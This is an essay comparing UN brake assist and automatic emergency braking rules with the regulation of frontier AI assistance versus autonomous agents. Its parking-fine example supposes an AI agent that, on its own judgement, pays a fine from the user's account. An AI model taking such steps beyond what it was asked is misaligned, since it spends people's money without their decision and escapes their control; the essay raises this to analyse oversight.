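# Brake assist, automatic emergency braking and frontier AI: should the law separate assistance from autonomous action?

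## Two kinds of braking help and the question they raise for AI

In modern cars, brake assist infers an emergency from how the driver presses the pedal and brakes harder than that pressure alone would. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses the car's sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes whether or not the driver has. Separate international regulations set the definitions and tests for each function. This separation suggests a way to sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems too, by whether they help with something a person has begun or act without anyone having begun the action.

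Suppose a driver is travelling at 40 km/h along a city street when the car ahead suddenly stops. The driver sees it and presses the brake pedal quickly, but too lightly to stop without a few more metres of road. Brake assist treats the quick press as a sign of an emergency and raises the brake pressure, so the car stops in time.

Another driver on the same street has turned to look at a child in the back seat. The car's sensors detect the closing gap and a warning sounds, but the driver doesn't touch the brake pedal, so the car brakes on its own. Software did only part of the braking in the earlier example, whereas here it does all of it without the driver asking for any.

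### Who writes the rules

The regulations are made in Geneva by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a permanent body under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Governments agree there on common technical rules for vehicles, with advice from industry and other groups. Much of the forum's work is based on a treaty, the 1958 Agreement. According to the forum's guide, UNECE's *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), the treaty had 56 parties and 149 regulations under it. A new regulation needs the votes of four-fifths of the parties present. It then enters into force unless more than a fifth of all parties object within six months. Each party chooses which regulations to apply. Some large car-making countries never joined, and Daily Sabah (2019) listed the United States, China and India as outside the agreement.

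Countries apply these regulations mostly through type approval, in which an authority certifies that a vehicle model meets a regulation before anyone may sell it. The manufacturer gives the national authority a description of the system and a representative vehicle to test. If the vehicle passes, the authority grants an approval number, and every car of that type carries a mark with a circled E and the approving country's number (1 for Germany, 2 for France). *UNECE Type Approval*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that every other party applying the same regulation accepts the agency's approvals.

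This procedure largely explains why the two kinds of braking have separate regulations. An authority certifies a described function with a test written for that function, and pressing the brake pedal in a set way does not show whether a car can detect a pedestrian. The same working party of the forum handles both regulations, so the separation does not come from rival groups of regulators. That working party dealt with brakes and running gear until 2018 and now deals with automated and connected vehicles.

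### What the rules oblige carmakers to do

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) sets requirements for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in vehicles that have it, but does not require vehicles to have it. Its introduction calls it an "if-fitted" regulation and adds that countries remain free to make AEB compulsory themselves. A carmaker that leaves AEB out of a car therefore breaks no rule in Regulation 152, though it may well break a national one. Many people still believe that the UN made AEB compulsory, partly because of headlines such as the Inquirer's *40 countries agree cars must have automatic braking* (2019), which ran above an Associated Press report.

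UN Regulation 139, on brake assist, works the same way, but the forum took longer to make that clear. The provisions were originally part of the general regulation on car brakes, where they applied only if a car had brake assist. They became a separate regulation in January 2017. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to Regulation No. 139* (2017) records that by November of that year Australia had proposed removing the old "if fitted" phrases and making sure that authorities could apply the new regulation only to vehicles with brake assist. A later version of the clarification reached the forum in 2019. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rulemaking, the clarification confirmed that Regulation 139 does not require brake assist to be installed, and it passed by forty votes to none.

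Both the European Union and individual states impose obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on cars and vans in two phases. Since July 2024, national authorities have had to refuse to register new cars and vans that lack AEB for vehicles and obstacles ahead. Since July 2026, the system has also had to cover pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation's table of requirements also lists brake assist for cars and vans, with a date of July 2022. Some other entries have a note saying that compliance is necessary only if the vehicle has the system, but the brake assist entry does not, so the natural reading is that new cars and vans must have it.

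Australia's method is easier to follow because one document contains both the obligation and the test. For brake assist, the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 89/00* (2017) reprints Regulation 139 as an appendix, sets aside the sections on approval procedure, and adds a short clause requiring vehicles to have a system that meets the appendix. The rule has applied to new models since July 2019. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/00* (2021) does the same with Regulation 152, for new models from March 2023 and for all new cars and light goods vehicles from March 2025. Australia combines the UN's brake assist test with a duty of its own, although the United Nations treaty record does not list it among the fifty parties that apply Regulation 139.

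The regulations therefore define and test the two kinds of braking separately, but they do not permit one and restrict the other. A carmaker selling in Europe or Australia has to install both systems and pass both sets of tests, so the split is not a precedent for leaving AI assistance alone on the ground that vehicle law regulates assistance lightly. It supports a smaller claim, that a function triggered by the driver pressing the brake pedal can go wrong in different ways from one triggered by conditions on the road, and that the two need different tests.

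The definitions do depend on the driver, however. Under Regulation 139, brake assist is a function that "deduces an emergency braking event from a characteristic of the driver's brake demand". Without a driver, it has no input. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R139* (2026), which went forward for a vote in June 2026, would prohibit brake assist from influencing the brakes while an automated driving feature is active.

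### From brakes to frontier AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write a letter, fix a computer program and explain a chemical reaction. Legislators need something they can measure, so they usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

People use these models in two broad ways. For example, someone who thinks a parking fine is unfair can ask a chatbot how to contest it. The chatbot explains the grounds for appeal and drafts a letter, and the person decides whether to edit and send it or pay the fine. The same person could instead tell an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools, to deal with the fine. The agent might log in to the council's website, download the photograph of the car, pick a ground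 for appeal, and write and submit the statement. It might also conclude that the appeal is hopeless and pay the fine from the person's account.

Both uses can produce uplift, the increase in what a person can do because an AI system helped. The uplift is harmless with a parking fine, but it matters in AI policy because the same kind of help could let someone carry out a cyberattack or make a dangerous pathogen when they couldn't have done so alone. A chatbot can provide uplift without taking any action in the outside world.

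Should a rule treat an AI system more lightly when a human starts its action? Such a rule might require fewer tests before release, weaken duties to report incidents, or reduce the developer's liability. It would rely on human initiation, a test that classifies a system's action by whether a person started it.

The test is appealing because a person who starts something has usually noticed the situation and wants a particular result, and a court knows whom to ask about it afterwards. A driver who stamps on the brake has already judged that the car must stop. Brake assist adds force, but the judgement that there is an emergency remains at least partly the driver's.

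But human initiation does not separate the chatbot from the agent in the parking fine example. The person started each one's work with a single sentence, so both count as assistance by that test, although the agent could spend the person's money and the chatbot could not. AI also differs from cars in that brake assist and AEB are separate functions, and an authority can test each on its own. The chatbot and the agent may run on the same frontier model, so a developer could not identify one product that assists and another that acts.

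### Starting, deciding and stopping

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish who starts an action, who decides its content and who can stop it. In ordinary life, these tend to be the same person. A person who writes a cheque starts the payment, sets the amount and can tear the cheque up. When software is involved, a person may do some of these things and the program others.

| | Who starts it | Who decides its content | Who can stop it |
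|---|---|---|---|
| Brake assist | The driver, by pressing the pedal | The driver chooses to brake; the system adds force | The driver, by releasing the pedal |
| AEB | The system | The system | The driver, for example by steering or flooring the accelerator |
| Chatbot drafting an appeal | The user | The model drafts; the user edits | The user, by not sending the letter |
| Agent handling the fine | The user | Mostly the agent | The user, if watching at the right moment |

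If the test is who starts the action, AEB is the most autonomous system in the table and the agent is mere assistance. But AEB seems less autonomous once we consider who can stop it. Regulation 152 requires that the driver be able to override the system, meaning stop it or take over from it, at any time through a conscious action, and European Union law has the same requirement. Having typed an instruction to an agent an hour ago does not by itself ensure that a person has comparable control over it.

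European vehicle law also classifies self-driving cars, and it does so by the role a person keeps during the journey. An "automated vehicle" can move for certain periods without continuous supervision, but the driver may still have to step in. A "fully automated vehicle" needs no supervision by a driver. The classification could hardly depend on who started the trip, since a passenger who enters a destination in a driverless taxi has started it in the ordinary sense, but nobody would say that the passenger was driving.

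Being able to stop a system is not a complete safeguard either. A person has to know that something is happening and have time to react, and under Regulation 152 the warning may come less than a second before the brakes engage. Some results also cannot be undone. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner a working recipe, the poisoner started the exchange and is the only person in a position to stop what follows, so the ability to stop it does not protect anyone else. A rule based on human initiation would correctly classify that exchange as assistance, but it does not deserve lighter treatment for that reason.

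Who decides the content is the hardest of these matters to settle, because it comes in degrees. In 2019, UNECE spokesman Jean Rodriguez told reporters who asked about AEB, "It will not drive, it will brake," according to Daily Sabah. AEB starts by itself, but it can then only slow the car or stop slowing it. Having so few options may be a large part of why governments were willing to let AEB act without the driver, and even to require it. An AI agent with a web browser and access to a bank account can choose among a great many actions, and its user's opening instruction may rule out very few of them.

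## Brake assist under UN Regulation 139

Regulation 139 applies to cars and vans. The original text, which the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 89/00 Brake Assist Systems (BAS)* (2017) reprints, defines brake assist by both its trigger and its result. The system infers an emergency from the driver's brake demand, and must then either help the driver reach the vehicle's maximum braking or bring the antilock braking system (ABS) fully into action. ABS releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking. When it does this continuously, the tyres are at the limit of their grip and pressing the pedal harder does not slow the vehicle any faster.

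Under the definition, the system infers an emergency from how the driver presses the brake pedal, and the road, other vehicles and pedestrians are not mentioned. A driver who stamps on the pedal in an empty car park gets the same help as one who stamps on it because a child has run out. A driver who brakes gently towards a stationary lorry may get no help, because a gentle press looks like ordinary braking.

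Brake assist exists because people brake too weakly. UNECE's *Proposal for draft amendments to Regulation No. 13-H* (2008), an early version of the rules by a group of experts, explains that many drivers do not use all the braking their cars can provide, particularly in an emergency. The group expected brake assist to shorten emergency stops for a large proportion of drivers and so reduce casualties, but it gave no figures for how weakly drivers brake or how many crashes the system would prevent. The regulation's tests don't provide those figures either, since they only establish that a car has a working system. But they do make it possible to calculate how much brake assist helps a driver who presses the pedal with a given force.

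### Category A: pressing hard

The regulation recognises two kinds of brake assist. A category A system detects an emergency from the force on the pedal. The brakes behave normally up to a threshold force, and beyond it each increase in force adds more braking than the same increase would below it.

Suppose a manufacturer declares a threshold of 100 newtons (N), roughly the force needed to hold up a 10 kg weight. At that force the car slows by 4 metres per second every second, written 4 m/s². The regulation requires this threshold deceleration to lie between 3.5 and 5.0 m/s². Suppose also that the car's maximum deceleration, with ABS fully at work, is 10 m/s². If braking simply kept growing in proportion to force, the driver would reach that maximum at:

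F_extrapolated = F_T × a_ABS / a_T = 100 × 10 / 4 = 250 N

Here F_T and a_T are the force and deceleration at the threshold, and a_ABS is the maximum deceleration. Without brake assist, the driver would have to add 150 N to the first 100 N. The regulation requires brake assist to cut that additional force by 40% to 80%, which leaves 30 to 90 N. The vehicle must therefore reach full braking at a total force between 130 and 190 N.

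To check this, a test driver makes five stops from 100 km/h on a dry, straight surface, pressing the pedal slowly enough each time to take about two seconds to reach full braking. The testers average the five curves of deceleration against pedal force and find where the average curve peaks. For heavier vans, and cars derived from them, the manufacturer may use brake-line pressure instead of deceleration.

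The percentages also limit how much the system can amplify the driver's braking. If the additional force falls to 60% of what it would have been, each newton beyond the threshold has 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the effect. If it falls to 20%, each newton has five times the effect. These two factors are the same for every category A car, whatever its threshold or brake strength.

The table applies this to the example car stopping from 100 km/h. The distances come from v²/2a, where v is the initial speed (27.8 m/s) and a is the deceleration. They are idealised because they assume the driver holds a constant force and the brakes respond at once.

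| Force on the pedal | No brake assist | Weakest help allowed | Strongest help allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 N | 107 m | 107 m | 107 m |
| 150 N | 64 m | 53 m | 39 m |
| 190 N | 51 m | 39 m | 39 m |
| 250 N | 39 m | 39 m | 39 m |

With Category A brake assist, a driver who presses the pedal with 150 N stops in 11 to 25 metres less, which could easily decide whether there is a crash. A driver who presses with only 90 N never reaches the threshold and gets no help. Category A therefore helps people who brake fairly hard but not hard enough. Its benefit on real roads depends on how many drivers fall into each group.

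The upper limit on amplification came from TRL, a British transport research organisation that tried out the test procedure and proposed a range of 40% to 80%. The 80% limit was meant to prevent a system from jumping straight to full braking as soon as the driver passed the threshold. With this limit, a driver beyond the threshold can still brake a little more or less. The procedure also correctly identified a vehicle whose system did not meet the requirements.

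In the Australian reprint, the inequality sign in the formula for this limit is reversed. Taken literally, the formula would allow the jump that TRL wanted to prevent. The reprint gives the correct range in words a few lines earlier, and UNECE's 2008 draft has the correct sign, so the additional force must be at least 0.2 of the extrapolated amount.

A cap like this is possible because the driver's force on the pedal and the car's deceleration are both easy to measure, so a regulator can set a maximum ratio between them. An equivalent is hard to identify for someone who types one sentence to a chatbot and gets back a working program.

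### Category B: pressing fast

A category B system detects an emergency from how fast the driver presses the brake pedal. The manufacturer tells the testers what pedal speed will activate it, for example in millimetres per second.

The test again begins at 100 km/h, but this time the driver presses the pedal quickly. Timing starts when the pedal force reaches 20 N. From 0.8 seconds later until the car has slowed to 15 km/h, the driver holds the pedal at 50% to 70% of the force that full braking would need without brake assist. Over that period, the car's deceleration must average at least 85% of its maximum.

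A car might need 250 N of pedal force for full braking, at which it decelerates at 10 m/s². If the driver presses the pedal sharply and then eases off to between 125 and 175 N, the car must still average at least 8.5 m/s². Without brake assist, the same car would decelerate at only about 6 m/s² at 150 N.

On the same idealised assumptions as before, and leaving out the first 0.8 seconds, the unassisted car stops in 64 metres. The assisted car stops in 45 metres if it just passes the test, and in 39 metres if it reaches its maximum. At 45 metres, the unassisted car is still travelling at about 54 km/h. It would quite possibly kill a pedestrian standing a metre further on, whom the assisted car would not reach even if it just passed the test.

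Category B has no upper limit on amplification. The regulation allows the system to raise brake pressure to the maximum as soon as it detects a fast press of the pedal, a jump that the rules for category A exclude. The driver's later force has much less influence on how hard the car brakes. The driver starts the braking in both categories, but in category B the system does more to determine its strength.

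### Where the boundary is soft

The 2008 draft also had a category C, for systems that detect an emergency from several inputs, one of which had to be pedal speed. The manufacturer had to tell the testers what the other inputs were and how the system combined them. UNECE's *Proposal for Supplement 9 to Regulation No. 13-H* (2009), the version that the working party on brakes sent to the World Forum for a decision, still had all three categories, but Regulation 139 has only A and B.

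The drafts don't explain why category C was dropped, but the experts' comments from 2008 suggest a likely reason. A category C system had to pass the same test as a category B system, and the experts conceded that they could not distinguish the two with their tests. Approving a car in a separate category would have added little if the authority could not check that it belonged there.

The definitions of the remaining categories also became looser. In the drafts, a category B system detected an emergency "based on" pedal speed. Regulation 139 changed this to "based primarily on" pedal speed, and a footnote leaves it to the manufacturer to declare that the system meets this condition. A system that uses several inputs can therefore probably be approved in category B if the manufacturer declares that pedal speed is the main one.

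Suppose a car's radar detects a lorry ahead and the software lowers the pedal speed that counts as an emergency. The driver still has to press the pedal, and the manufacturer could reasonably say that pedal speed remains the primary input. Yet the traffic ahead now helps to determine whether the car brakes fully. The 2008 experts wrote that later versions of the rules might allow other ways of identifying an emergency, such as radar. US rules have a separate name, dynamic brake support, for braking that combines the driver's pedal input with data from forward sensors.

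A car can also pass the category B test if the force on the pedal drops below the 50% mark, as long as its average deceleration stays high enough. The regulation sets no minimum force below that mark, so a car could deliver nearly full braking while the driver presses quite lightly. No test measures how quickly the assistance ends when the driver releases the pedal. The regulation leaves the system's wider safety to the general assessment of braking electronics under Regulation 13-H, the main UN regulation on car brakes.

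Manufacturers also have considerable freedom over the trigger. Each one declares the pedal input that activates its own system, so a car could pass the test with a trigger that few ordinary drivers would ever reach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulation No. 13-H* (2015) records that a Chinese research centre asked that year for a required trigger threshold, arguing that the trigger point might not always reflect human capacities. Some members of the working party worried that this would restrict design, and the proposal did not win support.

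The regulation does little to test for the opposite fault, assistance when there is no emergency. No test checks whether the system stays inactive when a driver presses the pedal quickly for some harmless reason. The closest check is the slow reference stop for category B, in which the system must not activate. This omission may be reasonable, since someone who presses a brake pedal usually wants to slow down, and the error is then only that the car brakes harder than intended. Still, the regulation relies on the driver's action to limit false activations and does not measure how well this works.

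A law that regulated AI more lightly when a person starts it would need its own version of "primarily". The developer of an AI agent could declare that the user's instruction is the main input, and for a short task that might be true. But over a long task the agent may read hundreds of web pages and files, any of which can change what it does next. An authority would need a way to test the declaration, and the brake regulation does not offer a model for one.

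### How brake assist got its own regulation

Brake assist entered the UN rules as part of Regulation 13-H. In 2008, the experts wrote that they did not intend to make it compulsory. They wanted to let manufacturers declare that a car had it and let authorities confirm this. A country that wanted to require brake assist, perhaps as part of a package to protect pedestrians, could then refer to an existing technical standard.

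From November 2011, UNECE's 2009 text explicitly allowed countries to refuse national approval to new types of car that lacked either brake assist or electronic stability control, and from November 2013 it allowed them to refuse to register individual cars on the same ground. Electronic stability control brakes single wheels to correct a skid, whether or not the driver is braking. The text nonetheless put the two systems in a single annex, and the letters "ESC" in the approval mark showed that a car met the requirements for both. The rule-makers evidently saw no need at that stage to separate functions that the driver starts from functions that start automatically.

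The later separation had an administrative cause. The forum was preparing a scheme under which one approval could cover a whole car, and it wanted separate regulations for separate systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to Regulation No. 13-H* (2013) traces the work from the first proposals by two industry associations, OICA for carmakers and CLEPA for parts suppliers. Much of the delay arose because some countries already required brake assist or stability control on the basis of the old text, and the working party wanted to be sure that those countries could continue to do so. Britain's expert agreed to lead a group on the transitional wording.

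The forum approved the new regulation by 41 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new Regulation on Brake Assist Systems (BAS)* (2016). Stability control moved to its own regulation, number 140, as part of the same exercise. The version of Regulation 13-H on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, now expressly excludes the approval of both systems from its scope.

The move created a small problem with the words "if fitted". They made sense in the general braking regulation, because a car without brake assist still needed approval for its brakes. In a regulation only about brake assist, they seemed to let a car without the system obtain a brake assist approval. Australia's amendment closed this gap, and GlobalAutoRegs (2018) reports that it passed by 38 votes to none. A type of car must now have brake assist to be approved under Regulation 139.

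That is a condition for getting a certificate, and it doesn't require anyone to apply for one. A sentence saying that the vehicle must have brake assist can easily be read as a general duty, and the 2019 clarification ruled out that reading. OICA had raised the wording at the forum, and GlobalAutoRegs notes that Australia's expert agreed to revise it.

The European Union required brake assist under Regulation 78/2009 on the protection of pedestrians well before Regulation 2019/2144 repealed it. Under the newer regulation, brake assist must meet UN Regulation 139.

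Australia also required brake assist on some vehicles before it adopted the Regulation 139 text for new models in July 2019. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 35/05 Commercial Vehicle Brake Systems* (2013) covered light goods vehicles, off-road passenger vehicles and passenger vehicles with a forward-control layout, in which the driver sits far forward. The 2017 rule set no compulsory date for models already in production and allowed them to keep meeting the earlier braking rules instead.

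### Vehicles without a driver

Since brake assist has no input without a driver, the forum had to settle how Regulation 139 should treat automated vehicles. It did so as part of a much larger review, in which expert groups looked through the UN vehicle regulations for provisions that needed changing for automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 139*, the European Commission proposed amendments on 11 September 2025. Later that month a wider proposal covered Regulation 139 and several others, including the one on AEB, and by November the working party had a formal document to consider.

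The working party adopted an amended version in January 2026 and sent it to the forum for a vote in June. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal deals with two situations. A new paragraph 1.2.3 concerns vehicles of categories X and Y, which are classes for automated vehicles. Paragraph 1.2 of the original regulation lists the vehicles that the rules do not cover, so the addition appears to exclude automated vehicles in these categories from Regulation 139 entirely.

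The ban on brake assist during automated driving applies in the other situation, where a person drives the car some of the time. When the person takes over again, the system can once more detect an emergency from the driver's demand on the brake pedal.

The forum very probably adopted these changes in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports that the forum adopted 92 amendments on fitness for automated driving, but does not name the regulations. The expert groups had submitted the same number of proposals by then, across 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

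The drafters did not count an automated system's own braking command as a "driver's brake demand", which would have kept brake assist working with software in the driver's place. Brake assist is meant to make up for people who recognise an emergency but press the pedal too weakly, and an automated system can command full braking when it needs it. A separate regulation now governs how such systems drive. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, and it requires manufacturers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the whole driving system is acceptably safe.

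## Automatic emergency braking under UN Regulation 152

An AEB system has to detect, without input from the driver, when the car needs to brake. Regulation 152 therefore covers matters that Regulation 139 can leave to the driver, such as how the system detects danger and what the driver can do if it brakes in error.

Governments have amended the regulation several times since it took effect in January 2020. The current version is the 02 series of amendments, with supplements up to January 2026. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft national rule, reprints that version in full.

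### From detection to braking

The car's sensors, usually a camera, a radar or both, measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. A car travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s) has a time to collision of two seconds when it is 20 metres from a stationary lorry.

The system normally warns the driver before it brakes. If the car is approaching another car too fast for automatic braking to prevent a crash, the warning must start at least 0.8 seconds before the emergency braking. If the system cannot foresee the collision that early, for example because another car has just cut in, the warning may come as late as the moment the brakes engage. For pedestrians and cyclists, the warning is never required earlier than that moment. The warning must include at least two of a sound, a light and something the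 driver can feel, such as a short jab of the brakes.

The system then demands a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s², about half of what a car can achieve on a dry road. It may reduce the braking if the danger passes, and the driver can interrupt both the warning and the braking.

At 60 km/h a car covers 13 metres in 0.8 seconds. Many drivers need longer than that to notice a warning, understand it and move a foot to the brake, so the warning probably does more to prepare them for the braking than to let them prevent it.

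Seiniger (2021), in a presentation on AEB rules, explained why these systems brake so late. The car cannot reliably detect what the driver intends, its sensors usually do not capture the whole scene, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Braking becomes safe once the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle. Systems typically brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash, and the driver can always override them because the calculation may be wrong.

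### What the car must achieve

The regulation sets the highest speed at which the car may still hit something after braking by itself. These are the limits for a lightly loaded passenger car, in km/h:

| Speed before braking | Stationary car (2020 and current) | Pedestrian (2020) | Pedestrian (current) | Cyclist (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
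| 45 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 35 | 45 | 35 | 40 |

A zero means that the car must avoid the collision. The limits for hitting a stationary car have not changed since the United Nations text of 2020, but those for pedestrians have become much stricter. The 2020 text allowed a car travelling at 40 km/h to hit a pedestrian at up to 25 km/h, but the car must now stop in time. The 2020 text had no requirement for cyclists. At some speeds, the limits are slightly looser for a fully loaded car. For example, one travelling at 40 km/h may hit a cyclist at up to 10 km/h.

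An impact at 35 km/h is still much less severe than one at 60 km/h. Braking from 60 to 35 km/h removes about two thirds of the car's kinetic energy, because that energy grows with the square of speed.

These limits also make it possible to estimate how late the braking may start. If a car brakes at a constant deceleration a, and its speed falls from v to u by the time it reaches the obstacle, the braking must begin at a time to collision of:

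t = (v² − u²) / (2 × a × v)

The regulation's standard dry road allows deceleration of at least 9 m/s². At that rate, a car must start braking 0.62 seconds before the predicted impact to stop from 40 km/h, and 0.61 seconds before it to slow from 60 to 35 km/h. At 5 m/s², both times are about 1.1 seconds. The calculation ignores the time brakes take to build pressure, but the close match suggests that the rule-makers expected braking to start at a roughly fixed time before the predicted impact and accepted the resulting impact speed.

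Seiniger's point about steering helps explain this choice. Swerving 1.8 metres sideways at 6 m/s² takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed. But to stop from 60 km/h, a car braking at 9 m/s² has to start 0.93 seconds before impact, when the driver could still swerve. A system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will therefore brake too late to prevent the crash, though it can still reduce the severity.

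The requirements cover speeds from 10 to 60 km/h for cars ahead and from 20 to 60 km/h for pedestrians and cyclists. They assume a straight, dry road in daylight, with one clearly visible obstacle. In other conditions the system may perform less well, but it must not switch off or change its behaviour unreasonably.

Testers run each scenario twice and may repeat it once if the car fails. In the pedestrian tests, a child dummy crosses at 5 km/h. The car may fail up to 10% of its runs involving other cars, 10% of those involving pedestrians and 20% of those involving cyclists. The manufacturer and the testers must analyse the cause of every failure.

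### The duties that come with acting unasked

The 2020 text required manufacturers to design AEB to avoid braking in situations where "the driver would not recognise an impending collision". The current text instead refers to situations with "no risk of an imminent collision". The Spanish version, *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), also has the new wording.

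Read literally, the old wording allowed the car to act only on hazards the driver could perceive, even if its radar detected others. The new wording depends on whether there is a danger, so the car may also respond to hazards the driver cannot see. That is sensible for a safety device, but it gives the driver less basis for judging whether the car was right to brake.

Manufacturers must explain how their systems handle four situations that could trigger false activations, and supply evidence from simulations, test tracks or roads. In one, a car rounds a tight bend at just over 20 km/h while a pedestrian stands behind railings on the outside. The pedestrian is briefly straight ahead, and the car gets within about 6 metres before it turns clear. The other situations are turning in front of a stopped oncoming car, following a car that turns off, and changing lanes before a roadworks sign.

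The testers can ask for a demonstration, but the regulation sets no maximum rate of false activations on real roads. Its introduction gives only a general aim that false braking should be rare enough that drivers leave the system on.

The driver's override may be any positive action that shows awareness of the emergency, even using the indicator. Each manufacturer must give the testers a list of the actions its system accepts.

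Regulation 152 does not require an off switch for AEB, and a US standard largely bans one. If a car under Regulation 152 has a switch, the driver must take at least two deliberate actions to use it, and it must not work above 10 km/h. A warning light stays on while AEB is off, and AEB turns back on the next time the driver starts the car. The two-action rule also applies if turning off stability control turns off AEB. Australia proposed in 2026 to add this stability control provision to older versions of the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026).

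The system must also check itself continuously and show a steady yellow light if it fails, including when dirt blocks a sensor. To test this, engineers disconnect a component, and the light must come on within ten seconds of the car exceeding 10 km/h.

| Duty | AEB | Brake assist |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic safety assessment | Yes, under Regulation 152 itself | Yes, under Regulation 13-H |
| Warning with the intervention | Yes | No |
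| Evidence on false activations | Four set situations | Only a slow reference stop for category B |
| Way to interrupt | Any positive action on the manufacturer's list | No separate test; the driver can release the pedal |
| Limits on an off switch | Yes | No |
| Failure warning | A specific light with its own test | Part of the general safety assessment |

For both brake assist and AEB, the manufacturer has to analyse what could go wrong with the electronics, and the testers check the analysis. This safety assessment is therefore not an extra burden on AEB. The assessment in Regulation 152 also requires a driver warning when the system fails, so the separate rules on the yellow light mostly add detail.

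The real additions are the duties to warn the driver, guard against false activations, let the driver interrupt the braking and limit any off switch. They are needed mostly because the driver has not pressed the brake pedal. A driver who has pressed it already knows that the car is braking, has a reason for braking and can end it by releasing the pedal.

### How well AEB works

The best evidence on crashes comes from the United States, where carmakers fitted AEB widely before any rule required it. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and the US road safety agency through the research organisation MITRE. Its January 2025 study covered tens of millions of vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers compared vehicles with and without AEB, and used crashes in which another vehicle hit the studied vehicle from behind as a baseline,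 since AEB should have little effect on those.

In one study, AEB reduced rear-end crashes by an estimated 49%. The reduction was 46% for the oldest model years in the study and 52% for the newest. The estimated reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles was only 9%.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found a larger effect on pedestrian crashes in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* (2022), with about 27% fewer among vehicles with pedestrian AEB. But Cicchino found no sign of a benefit in the dark on roads without street lighting, a condition that the Regulation 152 tests leave out. Neither study tested the UN rules directly, because vehicles sold in the United States do not need to meet them.

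GlobalAutoRegs' *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) examined 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 involving cars with AEB. AEB started braking in only 2 of them. A study of fatal crashes cannot count the crashes that AEB prevented, so it reveals little about the overall benefit.

The Finnish study is more useful for showing the limits of AEB. In ten cases, the system lacked a needed function, most often detection of crossing traffic. In eight, the driver's input prevented AEB from activating. The right to override can therefore reduce AEB's protection, although the summary does not establish how many of those eight crashes AEB could have prevented.

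### False activations and the crash in Paris

Reliable figures on false activations are harder to find, partly because road recordings often do not show whether an intervention was necessary (Betschinske and Peters, 2025, *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*). The driver may have braked or steered at the same moment, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

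The best-documented case is a crash in Paris on 11 December 2021, which France's land transport accident investigation bureau, BEA-TT, describes in *Rapport d'enquête technique sur l'accident d'un véhicule électrique* (2024). A taxi driver was manually controlling a Tesla on a street with a 30 km/h limit when the car braked sharply. The driver had not noticed any obstacle nearby, and BEA-TT concluded that AEB had probably activated falsely.

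The driver probably mistook the braking for the way an electric car normally slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator. To keep the car from stopping, the driver pressed the accelerator hard, apparently without realising how hard. That cancelled AEB, and the car accelerated strongly. The driver panicked and kept the pedal down. The car hit and killed a cyclist at 118 km/h, then hit street furniture at 140 km/h. About twenty people were injured.

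BEA-TT named the driver's failure to recognise the pedal error as the main cause. It listed the driver's poor knowledge of the car and the ability to cancel AEB with the accelerator as contributing factors. It recommended that Tesla remove this way of cancelling AEB, and that France seek to end the driver's right under Regulation 152 to interrupt AEB.

Tesla (2025) replied that this would make cars more dangerous. If a car braked in error with another vehicle close behind, the driver could not prevent a rear-end collision, which could be fatal at speeds above 70 km/h. The company also argued that Regulation 152 requires drivers to be able to override the system with the accelerator. That goes further than the text, which requires a way to interrupt AEB but mentions flooring the accelerator only as an example.

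The French ministry department responsible for vehicle rules also rejected the recommendation, arguing that AEB must not prevent drivers from controlling the car through conscious actions (DGEC, 2025). But it saw a flaw in how the regulation treats the driver's awareness. The Paris driver did not know that AEB was braking, so the department thought a sudden press on the accelerator should not have cancelled the braking. It wanted more precise criteria for awareness and a requirement that the driver be aware of the braking as well as the emergency.

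This seems the better answer, because a driver most needs to override the system when it activates falsely. But a car cannot observe awareness. It has to infer it from a movement of the foot, much as brake assist infers an emergency from a press of the brake pedal, and the inference can be wrong in either direction. A stricter test might have kept the brakes on in Paris, but it could also delay a driver who knows that the road is clear.

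Similarly, pressing an AI agent's stop or continue button is weak evidence of control if the person has misunderstood what the agent is doing.

### What followed at the UN

France raised the matter at the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles in September 2025. Its representative cited the Paris crash and media reports of false braking, and said the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) gives no number of cars or kilometres from which to calculate a rate, so the reports show that drivers complain about false activations but not how often these occur.

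OICA, the carmakers' association, pointed out that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. OICA also questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of the crash, given that the car had reached 140 km/h in a city.
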